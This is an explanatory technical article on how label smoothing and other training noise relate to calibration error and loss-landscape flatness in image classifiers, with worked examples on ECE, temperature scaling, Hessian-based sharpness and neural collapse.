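# How label smoothing, dropout, gradient noise and weight perturbation change calibration and the loss landscape in image classifiers

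## What calibration error and flatness measure

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as cat, dog and truck. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute these probabilities using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. A network's average confidence can differ from its accuracy. For example, its confidence might average 0.92 over a thousand test pictures when it picks the right class for only 864 of them. A hospital that uses the confidence of such an overconfident network to decide which scans a doctor should recheck will send the doctor too few.

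Engineers often add noise when training image classifiers by softening the labels, switching off random parts of the network, or perturbing the gradient or the weights. One argument for this noise is that it leads training to flat minima, settings of the weights where the training loss stays low even if the weights move a little. Many researchers associate flat minima with higher accuracy on new images. Determining whether the same noise also makes a classifier's confidence better match its accuracy requires measures of calibration and flatness, and the common measures of both have known defects.

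### From logits to confidence

The last layer of the network gives each class a score, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck become probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the network predicts "cat" with confidence 0.936. The margin is the logit of the true class minus the largest other logit, so it is 3 if the picture shows a cat and −3 if it shows a dog.

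Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for one picture is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the labelled class. Here the loss is 0.066 if the label is "cat" and 3.07 if it is "dog". Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step computes the loss on a small batch of pictures, finds its gradient (the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction.

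The loss keeps falling after the prediction is correct. Doubling the three logits in the example raises the probability of "cat" from 0.936 to 0.997, which cuts the loss to 0.003 without changing the prediction.

### Expected calibration error

A network is calibrated if 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 are right, and likewise for every other level of confidence. Exact confidences seldom repeat, so nobody can check this value by value. The usual workaround is to sort the test predictions into bins by confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, helped to make it the standard measure:

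$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $M$ is the number of bins, and $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$. Suppose the thousand test images fall into two bins. The first bin has 800 images, with a mean confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.93. The second has 200, with a mean confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06.

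The choice of bins can change the ECE considerably. If the network in the example instead got 90% of the less confident group right, it would be overconfident on 800 pictures and underconfident on 200, and the ECE would be 0.08. With all 1,000 pictures in a single bin, mean confidence and accuracy would both equal 0.924, and the ECE would be zero because the two errors cancel.

Wide bins hide errors in this way, while narrow bins can add apparent error because they contain few predictions. If a perfectly calibrated network makes ten predictions at confidence 0.8, it will often get seven or nine right, and the average gap from chance alone is about 0.10. With a thousand predictions in the bin, it is about 0.01. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) point out that this second bias is also smaller for more accurate networks. They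 found that in one family of networks, after a standard correction for confidence, ECE was nearly linear in classification error, but whether it rose or fell as classification error increased depended on the number of bins.

The bias in binned ECE is systematic and depends on the sample size and the bins, so averaging over more test runs does not remove it. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) found that the random spread of the estimate changed little with the number of bins or the estimation technique. Newer estimators do not use bins. The one proposed in *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) fits a correction to the network's probabilities on some of the test data and measures how much the correction helps on the rest. On average this gives a lower bound on the true error, whereas binned ECE tends to be too high. Most studies of training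 noise still report binned ECE, so a difference of a few thousandths between two methods should carry little weight, and figures from studies with different bins are not strictly comparable.

### What a low ECE leaves out

A network that gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 0.1, whatever the picture, is useless, but its ECE is zero because its confidence and accuracy are both 10%. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of nearly 2,000 experiments on correcting probabilities after training, points out that the easiest way to calibrate a classifier is to replace every prediction with the overall class frequencies, which destroys the classifier's ability to tell classes apart. It therefore does not rank methods by ECE. Several methods in the benchmark that did well on ECE made the predictions worse overall.

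Negative log-likelihood (NLL) can distinguish a useless network from an accurate one when both have an ECE of zero. It is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class, which is the cross-entropy loss computed on test images. The network that gives every class a probability of 0.1 has an NLL of 2.30. A network that gives one class 0.91 and the nine others 0.01 each, and is right 91% of the time, also has zero ECE but an NLL of 0.50.

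NLL has the opposite weakness, since it mixes two things. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, work with a known decomposition of it:

$$\text{NLL} = \text{calibration error} + \text{refinement error}$$

The calibration error is how much the NLL would fall if we replaced each network output with the true class frequencies among the images that receive that output. It differs from ECE, though both are zero for a fully calibrated network. The refinement error is the remaining loss, which reflects how well the network separates the classes. In a small residual network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the two errors reached their lowest points at different times in training. A kind of noise that lowers NLL may therefore have improved calibration, class separation, or one at the expense of the other, so ECE and NLL together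 are more informative than either alone.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which is applied after training and divides every logit by a single temperature $T$ before the softmax. An engineer picks the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on images held out from training. With $T = 2$, the logits 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence in "cat" falls from 0.936 to 0.736. The order of the logits stays the same, so the predictions and accuracy don't change. A $T$ below 1 raises confidence instead.

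Temperature scaling sets a hard standard for any training method that claims to improve calibration. Suppose plain training gives an ECE of 0.10 and training with noise gives 0.03, but temperature scaling brings both to 0.02. The noise has then done roughly the same job as a single number that can be fitted in a fraction of a second. If the noisy network keeps an advantage after scaling, the noise has changed something that multiplying all the logits by the same factor can't reproduce. Minderer and colleagues compare networks both before and after scaling because average over- or underconfidence can hide other differences between them. *Rethinking Early Stopping* cites a 2021 result by Wang and colleagues that changing the training loss can improve calibration before such a correction but not after it, which is some reason to be suspicious of improvements measured only before scaling.

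The ECE before temperature scaling still matters because many people use networks without scaling them, and a temperature fitted on one kind of image may not suit another. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) fitted temperatures on uncorrupted ImageNet images, then tested on versions with blur, noise, fog and other corruptions. For EVA, a large pretrained network, scaling increased the ECE by 0.018 at the second most severe level of corruption and by 0.034 at the most severe. Studies ought to report the ECE both before and after scaling, but many report only one.

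### From overconfident networks to underconfident ones

Concern about overconfidence in image networks goes back to Guo and colleagues, who in 2017 compared LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, with a 110-layer residual network (ResNet) on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The ResNet was more accurate but much worse calibrated. More depth, more width, batch normalization (a technique that standardizes activations during training) and less weight decay (a penalty on large weights) were all associated with higher expected calibration error (ECE). Calibration kept improving as weight decay increased well past the setting that gave the best accuracy.

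Their explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can only lower the loss further by raising its confidence. In one training run, the test NLL got worse while the test error improved from 29% to 27%, so the network was overfitting in its probabilities but not in its choice of class.

| Network | Pictures | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling | Source |
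|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | CIFAR-100 | 0.049 | 0.020 | Guo and colleagues |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 0.165 | 0.013 | Guo and colleagues |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 0.055 | 0.019 | Guo and colleagues |
| Vision Transformer | ImageNet | 0.038 | 0.021 | Hekler and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt | ImageNet | 0.094 | 0.016 | Hekler and colleagues |

The trend did not last. In 2021 Minderer and colleagues measured 180 networks and found that several recent families, among them the Vision Transformer (which adapts an architecture first built for language), were both accurate and well calibrated. Hekler and colleagues tested later networks and again found poor calibration, this time because the networks were underconfident. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with large-scale pretraining, is more accurate on ImageNet than their Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but has more than twice the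 ECE, because it is right more often than its probabilities imply. Rescaling with a single temperature removes most of the calibration error.

Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data, data augmentation and regularization as possible reasons, but did not isolate the cause. The result still matters for training noise, because noise that lowers confidence helps an overconfident network and harms an underconfident one. Most experiments on training noise use small networks trained for many passes over the same images, and these networks are still often overconfident. The findings may not carry over to a large pretrained network that is underconfident.

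### Measures of flatness

Calibration depends only on the network's outputs. Flatness is a property of the loss as a function of the weights, the so-called loss landscape. Write $\theta$ for the list of all $d$ weights and $L(\theta)$ for the training loss. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, with entries $H_{ij} = \partial^2 L / \partial\theta_i\,\partial\theta_j$. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so a small shift $\delta$ of the weights raises the loss by about

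$$L(\theta + \delta) - L(\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

The eigenvalues of $H$ are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. Researchers usually summarize them with either the top eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$, which is the largest curvature in any direction, or the trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues. The worst shift of length $\rho$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2\lambda_{\max}$, while a shift of the same length in a random direction raises it by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2\,\text{trace}(H)/d$ on average.

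Sharpness under the worst weight shift and under a random one can differ enormously. Suppose a model has a thousand weights, and the Hessian of its loss at a minimum has one eigenvalue of 100 and the rest zero. The worst shift of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, while a random shift of the same length raises it by 0.0005 on average. A minimum can therefore be flat for nearly every random shift and very sharp for the worst one, so calling it "flat" means little without specifying the measure.

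The Hessian of a large network takes a lot of computation, and some studies instead measure the rise in loss directly. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) measures the worst case by taking the largest rise within a ball of fixed radius around the minimum and dividing it by $1 + L(\theta)$. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) measures the average case by shifting the weights a hundred times by a small fixed distance and averaging the absolute change in loss.

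A third option keeps only part of the Hessian. The Gauss-Newton matrix is

$$G = \mathbb{E}\bigl[J^\top\,(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top)\,J\bigr]$$

where $p$ is the vector of class probabilities for a picture, $J$ holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures. The factor in the middle is the curvature of the cross-entropy loss in the logits, and $J$ carries it back to the weights. What $G$ omits is the part of the Hessian that comes from the curvature of the logits themselves. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, use the top eigenvalue of $G$ as a stand-in for that of the Hessian. The middle factor shrinks to zero as one probability approaches 1, so this curvature depends on confidence as well as on the position of the weights.

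### Rescaling the layers

In 2017 Dinh and colleagues showed that several of these measures can take almost any value for the same network. Their argument applies to networks with rectifiers, units that pass positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying the weights going into a rectifier by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, and dividing the next layer's weights by that number cancels the change.

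Two weights are enough to see it. Let the network compute $f(x) = b\max(0, ax)$, and train it on a single example, $x = 1$ with target 1, using the squared error $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(ab - 1)^2$ for simplicity. Every pair of positive weights with $ab = 1$ is a minimum with zero loss, and at each of them

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 1 \\ 1 & a^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 0 and $a^2 + b^2$. At $a = b = 1$, the top eigenvalue, which here is also the trace, is 2. At $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$, it is 100.01. The second network is about fifty times as sharp as the first, yet the two give identical outputs for every input, so they have the same accuracy and calibration. Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling can make the top eigenvalue of a rectifier network with one hidden layer arbitrarily large. They also show that an older definition of flatness, the volume of the connected region around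 a minimum where the loss stays nearly constant, fails because it makes every minimum of such a network infinitely flat.

Two measures try to avoid the problem by taking the size of the weights into account. The Fisher-Rao norm, due to Liang and colleagues, looks at how the loss on each picture responds when all the weights grow in proportion. That response is the inner product of the gradient with the weights. Rescaling a layer multiplies its weights by some factor and divides their gradient by the same factor, which leaves the product alone. Up to a constant that depends on depth, the norm is the square root of the average squared product. (Mason-Williams and colleagues print the formula without the square. It seems to need one, because the product is negative whenever larger weights would lower the loss, as they do for a picture that a simple rectifier network already classifies correctly.)

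Relative flatness, due to Petzka and colleagues, looks at one layer, usually the last:

$$\kappa = \sum_{s,s'} \langle w_s, w_{s'}\rangle\,\text{trace}(H_{s,s'})$$

Here $w_s$ is the row of weights that leads to output $s$, and $H_{s,s'}$ is the block of second derivatives for rows $s$ and $s'$. Despite the measure's name, a higher $\kappa$ means a sharper minimum. In the two-weight network the last layer is $b$, so $\kappa$ is $b^2$ times the curvature $a^2$, which is 1 for both versions, as it should be.

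Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) note in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization* that rescaling single neurons can still change measures built to withstand the rescaling of whole layers. They also found that ordinary training soon brought flatness back to a typical value after an artificial rescaling, which weakens the objection in practice. Dinh's construction shows that sharpness alone cannot determine how a network behaves, but sharpness may still be informative about the networks that training produces.

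### Whether flatness predicts accuracy

In the 1990s, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced the idea that flat minima are preferable, arguing that they take less information to describe and should therefore do better on new data. Keskar and colleagues supported this idea in 2016, reporting that training with large batches ends in sharp minima and lower test accuracy, while small batches of 32 to 512 examples lead to flat minima. Other researchers replied that changing the learning rate can compensate for the effect of batch size, which makes it harder to infer accuracy from sharpness.

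Zhang and colleagues then tested the link on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. It held reasonably well under plain SGD but was much weaker with some other training algorithms, including the widely used Adam. They think local flatness is an imperfect proxy for a global property, the total volume of weight settings that yield a given function.

*An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti, 2026) derives an exact version of relative flatness for the final layers of a common type of convolutional network, and reports a strong correlation between flatness and generalization. It also mentions earlier experiments in which networks with a smaller gap between training and test performance sometimes had a higher top Hessian eigenvalue. Some measures of flatness seem to predict accuracy for some training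 algorithms, which is a much weaker claim than the original one.

Accuracy does not determine calibration. Doubling every logit leaves the predictions and the accuracy unchanged, but it raises every confidence and changes the curvature of the loss. Experiments therefore have to measure calibration directly in networks trained with each kind of noise. Within a single training step, label smoothing changes the targets in the loss, dropout sets some activations to zero during the forward pass, gradient noise alters the gradient just before the weight update, and weight perturbation shifts the weights used to compute the loss.

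## Why growing confidence flattens the cross-entropy loss

If a network already fits its training images well, multiplying all its logits by the same number above 1 can both raise its confidence and lower the curvature of the training loss, so an overconfident network's loss can look flat. This happens because the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits depend only on the network's output probabilities.

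### The curvature in the logits

For one picture with labelled class $y$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$\ell = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Its derivative with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k - t_k$, where $t_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Differentiating again removes the constant $t_k$ and leaves the derivative of the softmax:

$$\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial z_k\,\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} p_k(1-p_k) & \text{if } k = j \\ -p_k p_j & \text{if } k \neq j \end{cases}$$

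This logit Hessian is the matrix $\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, the middle factor of the Gauss-Newton matrix. Every entry goes to zero as $p$ approaches a one-hot vector, with a 1 for one class and 0 for the rest. Each diagonal entry, $p_k(1-p_k)$, goes to zero because either $p_k$ or $1-p_k$ does. Each off-diagonal entry, $-p_jp_k$, goes to zero because at least one of the two probabilities does. The trace, $\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$, is 0.67 for three equally likely classes, 0.12 for the earlier cat, dog and truck example, and 0.006 after doubling that example's logits.

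The curvature doesn't depend on the label, so a confident mistake has as little curvature as a confident correct answer. Walter, Adilova and colleagues observed this in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (2025) with adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to make a network err. As they altered a picture step by step, the sharpness measured at that picture rose to a peak at the boundary between two classes, then fell to nearly zero on the wrong side, where the network was confident and the loss was high.

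For the last layer, the step from logits to weights is exact. The logits are linear in that layer's weights, so the Hessian has no extra term, and its trace for one picture is

$$\text{trace}(H_{\text{last}}) = \|\phi\|^2 \sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$$

where $\phi$ is the vector of activations entering the layer. Taleghani and colleagues derive the same formula for their convolutional networks and expect the trace to fall during training as the probabilities move away from uniform. They maintain that their flatness measure reflects the learned features and not just confidence. It does include the size of the features and weights, but the factor $p_k(1-p_k)$ still multiplies everything else.

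### Tripling the logits

Consider a two-class classifier whose logits differ by 2 on every picture. Its confidence is $1/(1+e^{-2}) = 0.88$. Assume it gets every training picture and 88% of the test pictures right, so it is calibrated on the test set. Now multiply the last layer's weights by 3.

| Quantity | Logit difference 2 | Logit difference 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| Test accuracy | 0.88 | 0.88 |
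| Gap between confidence and accuracy | about 0 | 0.12 |
| Training loss | 0.127 | 0.0025 |
| Test NLL | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| $p(1-p)$ | 0.105 | 0.0025 |

Curvature in the last layer's weights falls about 43-fold, in line with $p(1-p)$, because the activations entering the layer haven't changed. A shift in an earlier layer's weights reaches the logits through the last layer, so it now moves them three times as far. Because the Jacobian $J$ appears twice in the Gauss-Newton matrix, this multiplies the earlier layers' curvature by 9, so their Gauss-Newton curvature falls only about 5-fold overall.

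In earlier layers, the curvature of the loss grows with the scale of the logits until the logit difference reaches about 2.4, then shrinks. Increasing the difference from 0.5 to 1.5, for example, makes the curvature nearly six times as large. Larger logits therefore flatten the loss in these layers only if the network is already fairly sure of most training images.

Beyond that point $p(1-p)$ is close to $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin, so each extra unit of margin cuts it by a factor of about 2.7. *Ghosts of Softmax* (2026) notes that the largest safe training step estimated from the Hessian therefore grows exponentially with the margin. In the paper's experiments, however, the loss began to rise at a step length that depended on how fast the logits moved apart. In the tripling example, the Hessian estimate for the earlier layers becomes about five times longer, but changing those layers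 moves the logits apart three times faster, so the limit set by logit speed becomes three times shorter. A tiny Hessian is therefore weak evidence that the loss stays low when the weights shift by a realistic amount.

Measures that withstand the rescaling of layers described by Dinh and colleagues don't escape the problem, since that rescaling preserves the network's outputs and inflating the logits does not. Relative flatness multiplies the last layer's curvature by the squared size of its weights. In the example those grow 9-fold while the curvature falls 43-fold, so the measure still drops about 5-fold. Walter and colleagues generalize this to any score that combines a power of the weights' size with a positive power of the Hessian's size: on correctly classified pictures, it goes to zero as the last layer grows. (Their printed condition adds 1 to the Hessian's size, which would admit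 the weight norm alone as a sharpness score. The result needs the condition without that 1.)

### Inflated logits in trained networks

Ordinary training produces the same effect without rescaling any layer. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) trained a network to tell airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10 and tracked the two factors of the Gauss-Newton matrix separately. The top eigenvalue of the average $J^\top J$ rose throughout training, so the logits became more sensitive to the weights. Late in training, as the margins kept rising, $p(1-p)$ fell, and so did the top eigenvalue of the Hessian. A network trained on all ten classes behaved the same way. Squared error has constant curvature with respect to the output, so this mechanism can't produce a late drop there.

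Zhang and colleagues likewise note that, under cross-entropy, sharpness can keep changing after the network's classifications have stopped changing. Two researchers who measure the same kind of network after different numbers of training epochs may therefore report different flatness even when the accuracy is the same.

Walter and colleagues also inflated the logits deliberately, by multiplying the last layer of trained networks by a constant. With a factor of 100, a small residual network's accuracy under a standard gradient-based attack rose from 0% to 93%, its accuracy on ordinary pictures. The attack failed only because the flat loss left it without a usable gradient. The inflated network made the same predictions as the original, so adversarial pictures made with the original fooled it every time.

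### Weight decay as a test

Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, used this argument to predict that weight decay should produce sharper solutions, even though it usually improves accuracy on new images. As the weights grow, the derivatives of the logits grow polynomially in the weights, while the curvature of the loss with respect to the logits shrinks exponentially as the loss approaches zero. The exponential decrease eventually outweighs the polynomial growth, so the loss becomes flatter. Weight decay limits this flattening by keeping the weights small.

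The cleanest test was logistic regression on MNIST, in effect a network with no hidden layers. Granziol trained it for 1,000 passes over the data with weight decay of 0, 0.0001 and 0.0005. As weight decay increased, the top Hessian eigenvalue rose from 12.26 to 14.17 to 15.84, and validation accuracy rose from 93.48% to 94.00% to 94.08%. In this model $J$ consists of the pixel values, which training can't change, so essentially all of the extra curvature must come from less extreme probabilities.

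Deeper networks on CIFAR-100 showed larger effects, especially when they fit nearly all the training images. For these networks, Granziol used the Frobenius norm of the Hessian (the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues) as the summary measure.

- In a nine-layer convolutional network with training accuracy between 82% and 87%, weight decay doubled the norm from 0.01 to 0.02.
- In a 164-layer residual network with training accuracy above 99.8%, the norm rose 60-fold, from 0.00005 to 0.003. Validation accuracy rose from 73.12% to 77.36%.
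- In a wide residual network with training accuracy above 99.99%, the norm rose more than 400-fold and the top eigenvalue almost 30-fold. Validation accuracy improved by more than five percentage points.

I would not attribute all of these larger ratios to confidence.

Batch normalization makes a network's output independent of the scale of the weights just before it. Shrinking those weights tenfold, for example, leaves every prediction and confidence unchanged but raises the loss's curvature with respect to them a hundredfold. Weight decay shrinks weights, so it can raise curvature this way without changing confidence. Granziol measured neither confidence nor calibration, so the results for the residual networks can't separate the effect of confidence from that of weight scale. In logistic regression, which has no batch normalization, the top eigenvalue rose by a more modest 29%.

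Guo and colleagues found that stronger weight decay reduced ECE, while in Granziol's networks it increased sharpness. The two studies used different networks, but together they suggest that stronger weight decay can improve calibration while making the minimum sharper.

### Flat solutions that fit noise

In *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, Qiao and Wang (2025) prove how far the effect can go in a network with a single number as input and one hidden layer of ReLUs. Each label is +1 or −1, with a probability that depends on the input. The loss is the two-class cross-entropy, $\log(1 + e^{-yf(x)})$, where $f(x)$ is the difference between the two logits. They call a solution flat if the top Hessian eigenvalue is at most $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, because gradient descent is unstable around sharper minima.

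Take $n$ equally spaced inputs between −1 and 1 and give them any labels at all. For every positive number $\gamma$, some choice of weights fits each label with margin $\gamma$ and has

$$\lambda_{\max} \le O\bigl((n^2\gamma + 1)\,e^{-\gamma}\bigr)$$

With 100 inputs and a margin of 20, the expression inside the $O$ is about 0.0004, even if the labels are coin flips. In that case, the network would be almost certain at every input but would match only about half of any freshly drawn labels, so an extremely flat solution would have a calibration gap of about 0.5. This can't happen under squared error, because earlier work showed that every solution that fits noisy labels exactly is sharp.

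Qiao and Wang also prove that flatness helps when the network is uncertain about some training inputs. A flat solution must then be fairly smooth between the leftmost and rightmost of those inputs, though the guarantee weakens exponentially as the definition of "uncertain" loosens. The guarantee does not apply to a network that is certain about every training input.

Their stronger theorem assumes that the learned function is bounded, that its test loss approaches the best possible value as the data grow, and that it fits the data in the relevant interval at least as well as the true function does. The true function must also be fairly smooth. Under these assumptions, the excess test loss in the interior of the region where the true labels are uncertain shrinks at a rate of about $n^{-2/5}$, which is nearly optimal. This matters for calibration because the excess is measured against the true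 probabilities, so the network's probabilities must approach them on average.

None of this guarantees that gradient descent finds a good solution or avoids a bad one. In simulations with 80 to 400 inputs, gradient descent at a constant learning rate did not converge to the flat solutions that fit the noise, especially with more data. The theorem shows that flatness does not always imply good predictions, but it doesn't show that trained image classifiers reach such solutions.

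### Two ways to lower curvature

If the training loss includes a penalty on curvature, training can reduce that penalty in two ways besides rescaling layers. It can change the function so that the logits respond less to shifts in the weights, which makes $J$ smaller, or it can inflate the logits until $\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ is close to zero. Only the first is what people usually hope for from a flat minimum. The second can make an overconfident network worse, and a lower penalty could come from either change.

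Logits inflate most easily near interpolation, when the network classifies every training image correctly. With no misclassified images to penalize them, larger logits reduce the loss and, once margins are large enough, its curvature too. Morosini and colleagues point to the extreme case of a linear model on linearly separable data, where the weights grow without limit, the Hessian goes to zero and confidence approaches 1.

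If the classifier in the tripling example got only 88% of its training images right, tripling the logits would raise its training loss from 0.37 to 0.72, so training would tend to prevent it. Pictures near a class boundary also limit the flattening. A picture with two equal logits has $p(1-p) = 0.25$ however large the logits grow. If one training image in a hundred were like that, tripling the logits would cut the average of $p(1-p)$ about 22-fold instead of 43-fold. The flattening should therefore be weaker in large networks that fall well short of fitting their training set, and under weight decay or softened labels, which keep the optimal logits finite.

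Consistent with this, Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025) report in *Flatness After All?* that their flatness measure, a smoothed count of the Hessian's significant directions, reliably estimated the gap between training and test loss for networks that were not overly confident.

One remedy is to divide each image's logits by their standard deviation across classes before measuring sharpness, which cancels any common scale factor. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) applied this normalization to adaptive sharpness, which is measured by shifting each weight in proportion to its size. Among Vision Transformers trained on CIFAR-10 to at most 1% training error, the rank correlation between sharpness and test error was −0.68 without normalization, so flatter networks tended to be less accurate. Sharpness was not a dependable predictor of accuracy with normalization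 either.

The normalized measure has another drawback for studying calibration because it ignores the scale of the logits, which is what temperature scaling adjusts. It therefore can't distinguish a calibrated network from a copy with tripled logits, whereas the raw Hessian can make the overconfident copy look flatter.

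## Label smoothing

With ordinary labels, training can always lower the loss on a correctly classified image by enlarging the margin. Label smoothing prevents this by taking a small share $\alpha$ of the target probability from the labelled class and spreading it evenly over all $K$ classes. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the method in 2016 for the ImageNet network Inception, where it cut the error from 23.1% to 22.8%. It is now so common on ImageNet that some papers use it without mentioning it.

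Label smoothing uses fixed targets, but its gradient equals the average gradient under random label noise, where each label is replaced at every training step, with probability $\alpha$, by a class drawn at random. The two are equal because the cross-entropy loss is linear in the targets.

### Where the smoothed loss is lowest

The smoothed target for class $k$ is

$$t_k = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

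where $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the labelled class gets 0.91 and each of the other nine gets 0.01. The loss is $-\sum_k t_k \log p_k$, and its derivative with respect to the logit $z_k$ is still $p_k - t_k$. All these derivatives are zero only when the network's probabilities equal the targets. The ratio of two softmax probabilities is $e$ to the power of the difference between their logits, so the gap between the labelled class $y$ and any other class $k$ must be

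$$z_y - z_k = \ln\frac{t_y}{t_k} = \ln\left(1 + \frac{K(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\right)$$

In the ten-class example this is $\ln 91$, or about 4.5. With ordinary labels $\alpha$ is zero and the gap is infinite.

The smoothed loss reaches its minimum of 0.50 at a logit gap of 4.5 and rises as the gap widens further. At a gap of 10 it is 0.90, whereas the ordinary loss would be only 0.0004.

The best gap also grows with the number of classes. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it is 6.8 for 100 classes and 9.1 for 1,000, while the target confidence stays close to 0.9.

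### Curvature at the smoothed minimum

Smoothing doesn't change the formula for the logit Hessian, $\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, which doesn't involve the targets. It does change the probabilities at which training settles. The trace of this matrix is $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, which at the smoothed minimum is

$$1 - 0.91^2 - 9 \times 0.01^2 = 0.171$$

If training with ordinary labels reaches a confidence of 0.999, with the rest spread evenly over the other classes, the trace is 0.002, about 85 times smaller than with smoothing. Smoothing therefore keeps the curvature in the logits from vanishing as the network fits its training images.

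The curvature of the loss with respect to the weights also depends on how strongly the logits respond to changes in the weights. Smoothing tends to shrink the last layer's weights and its features, which are the activations that enter that layer. The two effects oppose each other, and a simplified model of the last layer can be used to compare them.

### Neural collapse

If training continues long after a network fits its training images, the features often settle into a pattern called neural collapse. The features of each class converge towards their mean. The class means become equally distant from their common centre and separated by equal angles, and the last layer's weights align with them.

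*Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (Guo, Ross and colleagues, 2024) studied this pattern in residual networks trained for 800 passes over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, another ten-class image set. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the networks collapsed faster and further than with ordinary labels, and their test error was lower. Part of the reason is that the smoothed loss reaches its minimum only when all the wrong classes have equal probability, which favours a symmetrical arrangement, whereas ordinary cross-entropy depends only on their total probability.

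For the theory, Guo, Ross and colleagues treat the features of every training image as numbers that training can choose freely, and add penalties on the size of the features and of the last layer's weights. They solve this model exactly. Their solution implies that the probability of the labelled class at the minimum is

$$p_t = 1 - \frac{K-1}{K}\,(\alpha + s), \qquad s = \sqrt{KN\lambda_W\lambda_H}$$

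where $N$ is the number of training images and $\lambda_W$ and $\lambda_H$ are the strengths of the penalties on weights and features. The formula holds as long as $\alpha + s$ is below 1. Only the sum of $\alpha$ and $s$ matters for the confidence, so the penalties have the same effect on it as a little extra smoothing. This fits Granziol's finding that weight decay can make minima sharper.

With ten classes and penalties for which $s = 0.0011$, the confidence at the minimum is 0.999 without smoothing and 0.909 with $\alpha = 0.1$. Smoothing roughly halves the logit gap, and so also the squared length of the features, which is proportional to the gap in this model. But it makes the curvature in the logits about 85 times larger. Together, these two factors make the trace of the Hessian for the last layer's weights roughly 40 times larger, so smoothing makes the minimum sharper by this measure.

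### Size of curvature and conditioning

Guo, Ross and colleagues nevertheless describe the landscape under smoothing as more favourable, meaning that it is better conditioned, which is a different property from being flat. The condition number is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian divided by the smallest. When it is large, the steepest direction limits the step size, so training progresses slowly along the flattest directions. Multiplying the Hessian by 100 makes a minimum 100 times sharper but leaves the condition number unchanged.

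At the minimum of their model, every wrong class has the same probability $p_n$. The non-zero eigenvalues of the logit Hessian are then $p_n$, which occurs $K-2$ times, and $K p_t p_n$, which occurs once. Their ratio is $K p_t$. For ten classes the figures are as follows:

| Logit Hessian | Ordinary labels, confidence 0.999 | Smoothed labels, confidence 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller eigenvalue (8 directions) | 0.00011 | 0.010 |
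| Larger eigenvalue (1 direction) | 0.0011 | 0.091 |
| Trace | 0.0020 | 0.171 |
| Condition number | 9.99 | 9.1 |

The eigenvalues grow 80- to 90-fold, while the condition number falls by only 9%. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the strength used in the experiments, the condition number would fall by about 4%. Such a small change can't explain much of the faster training that Guo, Ross and colleagues observed, though they suggest better conditioning as an explanation.

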